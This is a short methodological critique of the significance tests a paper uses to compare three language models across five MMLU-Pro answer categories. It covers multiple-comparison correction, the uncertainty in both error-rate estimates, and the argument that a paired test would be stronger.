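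The paper does report significance tests for a separate comparison of three models on MMLU-Pro. It compares the best model with the worst in each of five categories, and four of the five p-values are below 0.003. Choosing the best and worst after seeing the results makes large gaps more likely, but the same four results would pass a Bonferroni correction for all 15 possible comparisons (three pairs of models in each of five categories), which sets the threshold at 0.05/15, or about 0.0033.

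However, the test calculates how likely the weaker model's result would be if the stronger model's error rate applied to it. This treats the stronger model's rate as exact, although it is also an estimate. If the two estimates are about equally uncertain, allowing for both would raise a p-value of 0.0026 to roughly 0.03. Only the category of incomplete answers, whose p-value rounds to zero, would clearly pass the stricter threshold. Because all three models took the same benchmark, a paired test could give stronger results. The same applies to the Gemini comparison. A paired test would need only the labels for each question, which the researchers had already produced.
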